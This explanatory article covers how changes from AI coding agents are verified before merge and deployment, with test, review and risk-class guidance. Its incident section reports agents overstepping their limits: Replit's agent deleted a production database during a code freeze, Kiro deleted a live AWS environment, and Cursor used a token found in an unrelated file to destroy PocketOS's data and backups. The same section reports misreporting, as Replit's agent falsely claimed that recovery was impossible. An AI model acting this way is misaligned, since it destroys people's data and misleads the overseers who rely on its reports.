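# Verifying the work of AI coding agents before merge and deployment

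## How a change gets from a coding agent to users

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits it, runs commands and submits or releases changes with little step-by-step direction. Widely used examples are OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Their changes go through a process that teams built for human programmers. Someone proposes a change, automatic checks and reviewers examine it, it is merged into the shared code, and at some point users begin to rely on it. Verifying a change means establishing, during this process, that it does what the requester wanted and doesn't break anything that worked before.

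Software teams tested, reviewed and staged their releases long before language models could program. But these practices developed around people who wrote a few changes a day, understood most of them and answered for the results, and coding agents fit that description poorly.

### From request to operation

For example, an online shop charges $5 for shipping, and its manager wants to make shipping free on orders of $50 or more. She writes this request as an issue, an entry in the project's list of work. At this stage, people know only what she asked for, and her request is incomplete. She hasn't specified whether a $55 basket still qualifies after a $10 coupon, or whether a $48 basket qualifies if sales tax brings it above $50. She can decide these cases now. If she doesn't, whoever writes the code will decide them, possibly without noticing that there was a decision to make.

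The shop gives the issue to an agent. With Copilot this takes one step: a maintainer (a person responsible for the project) assigns the issue, and the agent writes the change and submits it on its own, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes. The agent searches the codebase, finds the function that computes the fee and edits it. With amounts in cents, the new version might read:

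```python
def shipping_fee(subtotal):
    if subtotal >= 5000:
        return 0
    return 500
```

The agent also writes a few tests and runs them. A test is a small program that calls the function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. At this stage, the only evidence that the code works comes from the agent's own workspace, and the agent alone decides that the work is finished.

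The agent then saves the change as a commit, a recorded version of the code with its own identifier, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase after it is checked. The pull request shows a written description beside a diff, which lists exactly which lines would be added and removed. The description is only the author's account of the change, so someone still has to compare it with the diff.

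Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds the software and runs checks on every proposed change. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) lists typical checks: a search for leftover to-do notes, a check of the code's layout, and tests of whether the new code works with existing functions and connected services. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) adds scans for security vulnerabilities. After a successful run, the team knows that one exact version of the code builds and passes these checks on a machine other than the agent's. A rule that the team wrote earlier, without this change in mind, determines whether the pull request may proceed.

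The next step is review, in which someone reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of agent pull requests that much of the research relies on, shows an example from GitHub, the platform where many teams store and discuss their code. A person commented on Copilot's pull request, and Copilot responded with a corrected commit. A reviewer can find out things that no test contains, for example by asking the manager what she meant about coupons.

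In practice, one developer usually handles an agent's pull request alone. A study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, reported in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who reviewed them and who committed to them. In 78.9%, a single developer read the agent's code, fixed what needed fixing and merged it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 39.7% of agent pull requests in a similar sample drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. These findings seem to conflict, probably in part because of how agents submit their work. Three of the five agents (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) have no account of their own and submit under the name of whoever started them. When a developer reviews and merges his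 own agent's work, the record therefore shows no second account and doesn't indicate how much of the code he read.

Some firms merge some low-risk changes without a person reading them. In a recap of its 2026 conferences, Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, reports that Arthur Viegers of Cursor claimed Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60 to 70% of low-risk pull requests. A two-line change to authentication still goes to a human, he said. Cursor sells coding agents, and the recap gives no data to support the claim.

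Merging adds the proposed change to the shared main version of the code. Someone with the right to merge decides whether to do this, or it happens under a rule. The shop can then test the new fee together with everything else that colleagues have merged in the meantime, which may give a different result from testing it alone. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human-authored ones in Java projects. The agent-supported ones changed more code (a median of 93 lines against 52), yet they merged after a median of 0.6 hours, against 9.7. Most of these projects are small, with a median of three people opening pull requests, so the short interval may be due more to people merging their own work than to careless colleagues. Either way, that interval is the most time anyone had to review the change before it merged.

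A build turns the merged code into the package that the shop's servers will run. It helps to know whether that package contains the commit that CI tested and the reviewer read. Deployment puts that version into operation where users or other systems rely on it. In many teams, no one makes a separate decision to deploy. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes pipelines that run tests, builds and security scans on every push (an upload of commits) and deploy the software if these pass. Where a merge triggers such a pipeline, approving the pull request may be the last human decision before the change reaches customers.

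Staff can see what happens to real orders only after the change goes live. They can then check which fee customers with a 50-dollar basket pay, whether an old version of the mobile app still displays 5 dollars, and whether the accounts add up. Teams often send a small share of traffic to the new version first (a canary release) and keep a way to return to the earlier version (a rollback). An engineer on duty or an automatic rule determines whether the new version stays.

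### Merging, deploying and acting on a live system

An agent with the right permissions can take three actions that affect the shop, and evidence that is enough to justify one can be useless for justifying another.

| Act | Example in the shop | What it alters at once | What needs proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | The new fee rule joins the main version | The code on which other developers build | The rule matches the request, and behaviour outside it stays the same |
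| Deploying | The servers start to run the version with the new rule | What customers pay | This version works with the live settings, data and neighbouring services, and the earlier version can return |
| Running a live command | A database command refunds shipping on last week's orders of 50 dollars or more | Records and money | The command selects the right orders, the agent has authority to run it, and a remedy exists if it goes wrong |

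If a faulty merge has not been deployed, developers lose some time and can reverse it with another commit. A faulty deployment reaches customers, and rolling back does not recover the shipping fees that the shop failed to collect. The refund command has the fewest safeguards because it produces no pull request unless the team requires one, so there is no CI run beforehand and no diff to read. Passing tests for `shipping_fee` provide no evidence about the command, because it does not use that function.

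Changes to settings fall in the same class. The shop may keep the new rule behind a feature flag, a switch in the running software that turns a function on or off without a new deployment. This lets the team deploy on Monday and offer free shipping on Friday, but turning the flag on is itself a change to a live system. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that the fastest controls usually sit outside the code pipeline, where more people use them with less review. One of its examples is the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025, which lasted nearly six hours. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which made a configuration file too large, and the oversized file crashed the company's proxy software. The permissions change triggered the outage, but the proxy's failure to handle an oversized file was an ordinary software defect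 already in the deployed code.

### The two errors of a check

Any check, whether a test, a reviewer or an alarm on the live system, can accept a bad change (false acceptance) or reject a good one (false rejection).

Suppose the agent had written `subtotal > 5000`, a difference of one character. An order of exactly 50 dollars would then pay for shipping, contrary to the request. Suppose also that the agent's tests were these:

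```python
assert shipping_fee(6000) == 0
assert shipping_fee(4000) == 500
```

Both tests pass on the faulty version, but they would also pass on the correct one, so they can't distinguish the two. A third line, `assert shipping_fee(5000) == 0`, would fail on the faulty version. Because a test result depends on both the code and the tests, a pass reveals little about the code until one knows what the tests would have caught.

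Tests can just as easily reject a correct change. An older test in the same codebase may assert that a 60-dollar order incurs a 5-dollar charge, as it did until yesterday. The correct change makes that test fail, and somebody has to update it. In the diff, this legitimate edit looks much like one that changes a test to hide a real bug.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, and uses a check that stops 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly stops 5% of the sound ones. The check stops 80 faulty changes and 45 sound ones, so more than a third of its rejections are false alarms. It lets through 855 sound changes and 20 faulty ones. If the team receives 10,000 changes of the same quality, 200 faulty ones get through, even though the check is as accurate as before. A stricter setting would usually catch more faulty changes but also raise more false alarms, and people who see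 many false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously.

Real figures rarely allow this calculation. Stripe, a payments company, released its payments interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, about 18%, because they failed their checks. As paddo points out, Stripe never said how many were false alarms, so the checks could be catching bad releases or rejecting good ones. The figure also leaves out bad releases that stayed up.

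A test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour is right, usually an assertion like those above. Without one, a test passes as long as nothing crashes. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 test-file changes by five coding agents and found weak or no explicit assertions in 80.2%. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the study classified only the lines each pull request added, and an edited file may already contain good assertions. Among newly created test files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, and their successors may do better. Still, the presence of test files in a pull request is poor evidence by itself that the change is well tested. Coverage and mutation testing are better evidence, because they measure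 which code the tests run and which faults they would detect.

### What is different when the author is an agent

Agents now submit far more changes than they did in mid-2025. Li and colleagues collected 932,791 agent pull requests, dated up to 1 August 2025, from 116,211 repositories (a repository is a project's stored code and its history). According to Tom's Hardware, GitHub's annual report, published on 28 October 2026, shows that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The September share was about 110 million pull requests, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

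The counts measure different things because Li and colleagues relied on marks that agents leave behind, such as bot accounts and labels, whereas GitHub can observe its whole platform. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a small independent check, found a public sign of an agent in 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests, about half of GitHub's share. Unmarked agent work and private projects could account for much of the gap. In the older dataset, one project supplied 39.3% of the 19,403 pull requests that *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew from the more popular repositories. Averages from that dataset, including those on review above, may therefore partly reflect the habits of a few heavy users.

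The number of reviewers has not grown with the agents' share, whatever its exact size. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* describes a developer who can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. According to @IT, 90% of agent-started pull requests were merged within two weeks in September 2026, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. In February, the rate for agent-started pull requests was 83%, lower than for the rest. Either better code or tired reviewers could explain the change, because mistaken approvals raise the merge rate just as correct ones do.

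Another difference is that one model commonly writes both the code and the tests. If a human colleague writes the shop's tests from the manager's request, the error goes unnoticed only if she misreads "or more" in the same way as the programmer. An agent that has taken the phrase to mean "more than 50" may write `subtotal > 5000` and then a test asserting that a 50-dollar order is charged 5 dollars. This test has a strong assertion and checks the exact boundary, but it would fail if someone corrected the code. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that recorded what the code did instead of what it should do. More tests from the same model would not help much here, but a test that someone derived separately from the request would.

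The agent also describes its own work, and it writes well whether or not the code is correct. It could write "Orders of 50 dollars or more now ship free; all tests pass" above either version of the function. When people wrote the code, a vague or hesitant description sometimes warned the reviewer that the author didn't fully understand the change. GitHub, which sells Copilot and so has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem, warns of agent code that "looks complete" and of code that compiles, passes every test and is wrong. It adds that an agent has no information about a team's past incidents or about operating limits that nobody wrote into the repository.

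Finally, an agent can act on its conclusions immediately. A programmer who believes the fee rule is finished usually has to wait for somebody or something before it goes live. An agent with the necessary credentials can deploy it within seconds of reaching the same belief. Agents can also operate live systems, and Vercel advertises more than 200 commands that they can use to run its platform. In a June 2026 press release for its products, Vercel stated that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its infrastructure, up from less than 3% six months earlier. No outside party appears to have checked this claim. As paddo notes, the total also includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site that let people look at a proposed change. Agents generate a great many of these. The claim is therefore good evidence about who starts deployments on Vercel, but it doesn't show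 how many of the agents' versions reached customers.

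## What happened when agents acted without proof

Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 are often cited in arguments about coding agents. In three of them, an agent with access to a live system deleted something that people relied on. The fourth was a series of outages at Amazon's online shop, although it isn't clear that an agent changed anything there. Much of the public information about all four comes from people with a product or a reputation to defend, and they disagree about some of the facts.

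### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build and host software by instructing an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, tried it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. He had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which holds the live data. Lemkin reported this in posts on 18 July 2025, which LatestLY reproduces.

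Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which he said should never be possible. Nobody had asked for a change to the database, and the agent had been instructed to change nothing. Apparently nothing in the platform enforced that freeze, and there was no proof that the agent couldn't reach live data while it was working on unfinished code.

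When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were false. Lemkin wrote afterwards that the rollback did work, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own description of rollbacks as including database changes, so checking the documentation would have cast doubt on the agent's answer. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

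When Lemkin asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. These widely quoted answers are poor evidence of the cause, because the same agent had just given a confident but wrong account of the rollback.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback and add a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without putting live code at risk. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem of the incident. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it protects live data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

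### Kiro at Amazon Web Services, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 for its own engineers and outside customers. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a live system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. Customers who used the system to examine their cloud costs lost access to it for 13 hours.

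Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to repair a test system that nobody is using, but on a live system it keeps the service down until the rebuild is finished. Before the agent went ahead, someone needed a list of what it would delete, an estimate of how long the rebuild would take and a reason to think a milder repair wouldn't work. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

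Amazon said in a public response that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

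The two accounts conflict less than the tone of Amazon's statement suggests. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change or that it was a deletion. Its spokesperson called the event "brief" in a reply to Reuters carried by The Standard, but Amazon's public statement gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours. Corey Quinn, a critic who writes about AWS for a living, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) that the phrase "one of 39 regions" plays down the event, because the service failed throughout Amazon's separate mainland China division.

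Several employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been at the centre of a second, earlier disruption, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon said in its statement that the claim that a second event affected AWS was "entirely false", but GeekWire reports that an AWS spokesperson then explained that this event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore disputes which part of the business had the second incident, but has not denied that there was one.

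The damage stayed small mainly because Cost Explorer is a reporting tool. Customers' servers, storage and databases kept running. Afterwards AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, so a colleague must agree before anyone works on a live system.

### Amazon's shop, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't complete purchases, check their account details or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Fortune's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week (Roytburg, 2026).

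Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The briefing note, which the Financial Times saw, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to the newspaper, Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

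Amazon replied the next day that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The note and the reply could both be accurate. The note covers several months, going back to the third quarter of 2025 according to Roytburg, while Amazon's reply covers outages within about a week. They also use different terms. An engineer who types a bad command on a chatbot's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that never came into force, or Amazon may not regard it as a new requirement. Internal documents obtained by CNBC and cited by Roytburg mention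 "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop, so Amazon was at least discussing tighter controls.

Neither side has said publicly that the six-hour outage was the incident involving the wiki, so some of the coverage was wrong to cite the outage as a proven case of AI-written code bringing down Amazon's online store.

In the wiki incident, nobody confirmed that the page described the current system. A date on the page, a named owner or a read-only check of the live configuration might have been enough. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance, and concedes that its systems let the engineer's mistake have "broader impact than it should have". Quinn emphasizes this concession because it means one person acting on bad information could damage a large part of the store. Limits on how far a single change can spread would have helped, whether a person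 or an agent suggested the change.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, which hosts software and databases. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about a day after the deletion. The *Railway API* page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

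The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's team had given it a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying things out. It then went through these steps:

1. The agent found that a credential did not match, and it set out to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway.
2. It had no token for this, so it searched for one. A token is a string of characters that proves to a service that the sender may give it orders. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
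3. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The same token could also delete volumes.
4. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs operate the service. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. It also held the backups, so these disappeared too.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

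Before the fourth step, the agent needed to know which environments used the volume, and a read-only query could probably have shown this. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. As with Replit, the model produced this explanation after the fact, though here it fits what happened. Crane also treats the explanation as a confession to breaking explicit safety rules, but the rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, the program that records versions of code, and a request to delete a volume isn't a git command. A written rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and even a better rule would have worked only if the agent followed it. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the services an agent calls must enforce the limits.

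The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day reconstructing later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reports, so accounts that end before the recovery are out of date. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, opens by mentioning a post that readers had probably seen "in the last day". It already describes the data as recovered, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news service for developers. The recovery therefore came more than 30 hours after the deletion and probably within a few days of it.

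If a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, is right, the recovered data came from a snapshot that Railway kept for disasters. PocketOS had not arranged the snapshot and, judging by Crane's post, did not know it existed. In the same thread, another customer asks for the same help after a command inside the database erased its contents. Someone who may or may not work for Railway replies that this case is very different, because Railway's safeguard is for deletions of whole volumes. If a command like that had erased PocketOS's data, the company might not have got it back.

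Railway admitted that it gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion only if they made it through the website's dashboard. Deletions through the API, which programs use, took effect at once and could not be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions as well, and daily.dev reports that it now delays the deletion of backups too.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives complete control. According to a summary by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, Railway says that the agent used a token with access to the whole account and that Railway should make it easier to choose a suitable scope. This implies that narrower tokens existed, but not that PocketOS could have had one that managed domains but couldn't delete storage, which is the restriction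 that would have mattered. Crane had also contacted lawyers by the time he wrote, and he says little about his own company's decision to rely on backups stored beside the original. The discussion of rollback planning returns to separate backups and tests that restore them.

### Why better tests would have changed little

As far as anyone has reported, none of the three deletions went through a pull request, so they bypassed review and CI, as the refund command in the shipping example would. Even if PocketOS had tested every boundary in its booking rules, all of those tests would have passed a minute before the deletion.

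The six-hour outage at Amazon's online store is the exception, because it followed a code deployment. Running tests, comparing interfaces or first releasing the code to a small share of customers might have caught the fault. Amazon hasn't published what the fault was, so nobody outside the company can say which.

The missing evidence was different in each incident. Replit lacked proof that its development environment was separate from live data, and AWS lacked a second review of a planned deletion. PocketOS needed to know what its token allowed and where its backups were, and it could have found out weeks before the agent started work. Limits on the agents' credentials would have done more to prevent these incidents than higher test coverage, and those limits belong with the gates that an agent can't change.

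### AI error or access error

Amazon defended Kiro by saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", because any tool or person with the same permissions could have done the same. Much of this is right, since the request that erased PocketOS's volume would have had the same effect if an employee had typed it. The argument also points to a practical remedy, because a company can correct a role's permissions in an afternoon but has no such quick way to make a language model reliable.

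Explaining the December outage as "user error, not AI error" leaves out the agent's part in causing it. The outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and the agent's decision to delete. A correct role would have blocked the deletion, but a more cautious decision would also have kept Cost Explorer up, even with the faulty role.

The comparison with manual action also depends on whether such changes already needed a second person's approval. The Financial Times's sources say they normally did. If so, an engineer working by hand would have faced a check that Kiro did not. But Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards, which suggests that approval was not compulsory before and that an engineer alone could have made the same mistake. Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate.

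The fact that a person could make the same mistake as an agent doesn't mean that people make it as often. Few employees who hit a credential mismatch in staging would search unrelated files for another token and use it to delete storage without asking anyone, although some have certainly done things as rash. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It published no figures with that statement, so readers can't tell whether it had compared how often mistakes happen with and without the tools.

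Even if agents are no more error-prone than people, they may cause more incidents because they do more. Suppose one live command in 100,000 destroys something important, whether a person or an agent runs it. A team whose engineers run 1,000 such commands a week can expect an accident about every two years. If it adds agents that run another 20,000 a week, it can expect one about every five weeks. Permissions that were tolerable at the old pace would be too loose, even if Amazon's claim about error rates is true.

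### How often this happens

Nobody has published a reliable rate of incidents per agent-made change. The four cases can't supply one, since they became known through an angry customer, a leak or a newspaper. A company that deletes its own staging data and quickly restores it has no reason to tell anyone. The AI Incident Database can't supply a rate either, because it collects reported harms and doesn't count the changes that went well.

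Amazon's briefing note is stronger evidence because it draws on the company's internal records. But it describes a "trend of incidents" without giving a number, and it lists AI-assisted changes as one of several factors. Amazon had also cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left them with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. If incidents did rise, the effect of the new tools would be hard to separate from the effect of having fewer staff.

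Surveys on outages and AI-written code do not show how often such code causes incidents. Most come from vendors that sell testing, monitoring or security products, and a high figure helps them sell. The usual question is whether the respondent's company has had an incident that he or she attributes to AI-generated code. If 200 of 500 engineering managers say yes, then 40% of them recall at least one such incident, but the share of changes that cause one is still unknown. A yes counts the same whether the firm merged 50 agent changes or 50,000, and whether it had one incident or thirty.

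The answers also depend on how each manager assigns blame. For that week in March, a manager at Amazon's shop could truthfully answer no if asked about AI-written code, but might have to answer yes if asked about AI-assisted changes. Most companies don't record which lines an agent wrote, so many respondents will be guessing.

Dividing known incidents by known changes is also misleading because pull requests leave out the commands that agents run directly on live systems. If agents had caused 1,000 serious incidents in September 2026, when GitHub had 110 million pull requests, the rate would appear to be one in 110,000. But the incidents would include deletions like those at Replit, AWS and PocketOS, whose commands would be missing from the pull requests. A usable rate would need a log of every live command and merge, a definition of an incident that the company set beforehand, and the same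 figures for human work of similar risk. A large company that requires its agents to identify themselves could collect all of this from its own systems.

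## Deciding how much proof a change needs

A new way of charging credit cards needs more proof than a spelling correction. If a team checks both lightly, it will sooner or later charge customers the wrong amount, but checking a spelling correction as thoroughly as a payment change wastes hours. Someone has to decide what evidence each change needs, ideally before the agent starts.

### Setting the standard before work begins

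Once the agent has finished, a reviewer tends to judge whatever evidence exists. If the pull request contains twelve passing tests, she checks whether they look reasonable and may never think of a missing thirteenth. A manager who wrote down in advance that a customer with a 55-dollar basket and a 10-dollar coupon must pay for shipping will notice if no test covers that case. Insisting on a missing test is also harder when it would delay a finished feature.

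A person should set the standard, because an agent could choose one that its change already meets. This can happen without bad intent, because an agent that misreads the request can build the same mistake into both its criteria and its tests. The agent can still usefully suggest criteria, including a long list of unusual cases, but a person should approve them before the work starts.

The standard of proof chosen early on is a minimum. PocketOS's agent began a routine task in staging and ended up deleting live data, so a standard suited to the original task would have been far too low for what it did. If a task turns out to involve something more sensitive, the agent should stop until someone has set a higher standard.

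### Questions that sort changes

Five questions separate most harmless changes from dangerous ones:

- Whom would a fault affect? A few employees who read an internal report can ask a colleague about a strange number, but thousands of customers can't.
- How soon would someone notice? A broken checkout page brings complaints within minutes, while a rounding error in sales tax may go unnoticed until an accountant closes the quarter.
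- Can the team undo the change and its effects? Restoring an old page layout is easy, but nobody can recall an email.
- What data or money does the change touch?
- How well do existing tests cover that part of the software?

The size of a change is a poor substitute for these questions. DevToCash's *Build a Deployment Risk Scoring Agent* (2026), a post on a practitioners' blog, contrasts a three-line change to a payment service late on a Friday with a 400-line rewrite of a project's README. Its warning signs include changes to a database's structure, new versions of outside packages and a high recent failure rate in the affected service. The post gives no data on how well these signs predict failures, but a pipeline can detect most of them automatically.

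### Calculating the expected loss

A rough calculation combines the answers:

expected loss = probability of a defect × (harm per hour × hours until noticed and undone + harm that cannot be undone)

Suppose an agent rewords a help page. The team thinks the new text has a 5% chance of misleading customers, which would cost 50 dollars an hour in extra support calls. Someone would notice and restore the old text within half an hour, with no lasting harm.

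0.05 × (50 × 0.5 + 0) = 1.25 dollars

Another agent changes how the company takes payments. The team estimates a 2% chance of a defect, because good tests already cover the area. But a defect would cost $20,000 an hour for three hours, plus $100,000 that the company could never recover.

0.02 × (20,000 × 3 + 100,000) = 3,200 dollars

The wording change is more than twice as likely to contain a defect, but its expected loss is about 2,500 times smaller, so it needs much less proof.

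The result also limits how much a check is worth. A check that catches 80% of defects would save an average of 2,560 dollars on the payments change, which could justify several days of an engineer's time. On the wording change it would save an average of one dollar, which pays for 36 seconds of that time at 100 dollars an hour.

The separate terms show which kind of proof would help most. If the team could undo a payments fault in 15 minutes instead of three hours, the expected loss would fall from 3,200 to 2,100 dollars. Nearly all of the remaining expected loss comes from the 100,000 dollars that a rollback can't recover. The team can reduce that part only by finding the defect before release or exposing fewer customers to it.

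A team can only estimate the probability of a defect. One starting point is a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, of technology changes at financial firms in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major ones resulted in an incident. These changes predate coding agents and had already passed whatever checks the firms used, so the defect rate in an agent's unchecked code is probably higher. A team's own records are a better guide than either figure. The estimate can be quite wrong without affecting the decision. For example, if the team has underestimated the wording risk by a factor of three, the expected loss is still under $4.

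The formula is less reliable for disasters. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a certain $10,000 loss, but a small company might survive only the second. Any change that could destroy the company or injure someone belongs in the strictest class, no matter how unlikely a fault is. The formula also treats each change separately, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of changes.

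### Four risk classes

Doing this calculation for every change would take too long, so a team can sort changes into a few classes and set the minimum proof for each. The table below shows one possible scheme. A contract check tests whether a component still accepts, returns and guarantees what other software expects of it.

| Class | Tests | Contract checks | Review | Release | Rollback proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
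| Routine: wording, comments, documentation | Existing CI checks pass | None if no interface changes | Automatic, and a person reads a random sample | Next normal release | Previous version is available |
| Ordinary: features whose faults are easy to see and cheap to reverse | A test for each acceptance criterion | Automatic comparison of old and new interfaces | One person who did not direct the agent | Normal release while someone watches the relevant figures | Previous version works with current data |
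| Serious: payments, logins, personal data, widely used interfaces | Also failure cases, and evidence that the tests catch faults | Also tests based on how known users call the interface | Two people, including one responsible for the area | Canary release with stopping limits set beforehand | Team has rehearsed the return |
| Irreversible: deleting or converting data, sending money | Trial run on a recent copy of the data | List of everything that uses the data | Owner approves the exact command or script | Small batch first, then a check of the results | Someone has restored a separate backup |

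The free-shipping rule would be an ordinary change for a small shop, because a fault costs about 5 dollars an order and shows up in the daily totals. A retailer with thousands of orders an hour should treat it as serious. The command that refunds last week's shipping fees is irreversible at either company, even though it also involves only about 5 dollars an order.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends a similar scale, though this is not a measured result. A high-risk change might need tests by both people and models, security checks, review by the code's owner and a canary release, while a documentation change might need far less.

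For serious changes, the team should name the reviewers instead of waiting for volunteers, because few people want to review such changes, whoever wrote them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed willingness to review eight types of change. For simple cleanup, 86.2% were willing when a person had written the code and 73.6% when an AI had. The figures fell to 23.0% and 12.1% for changes to performance, and to 12.1% and 11.3% for a high-risk category that includes concurrency (code in which several operations run at once).

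### Assigning changes to classes

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has tried automatic sorting on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that merges some changes without a human reviewer. Most agent-written changes go through these steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law.
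2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in live operation. In some parts of the company, changes from sources with a strong safety record pass if they are among the safest 50%, and those from other sources if they are among the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the code. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 that the change is safe, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
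4. RADAR merges the change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Some of these changes come from stored prompts that each give an agent one kind of task. A prompt qualifies only after a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals or rejections, and it has a daily limit on merges. By default, a change by a human programmer must be among the safest 5%. The limit for agents is looser, but they do narrow, repetitive work under these prompts, such as removing unused code.

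RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The merged changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and the team reverted them a third as often. This shows that a company can run such a system at scale, but not that skipping human review is harmless. RADAR selected these changes because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under any review. A better comparison would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or to human reviewers.

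Adams and colleagues also report that Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. They don't give the earlier approval rate, so readers can't tell how much it rose. Their claim that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" can't be literally true, because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

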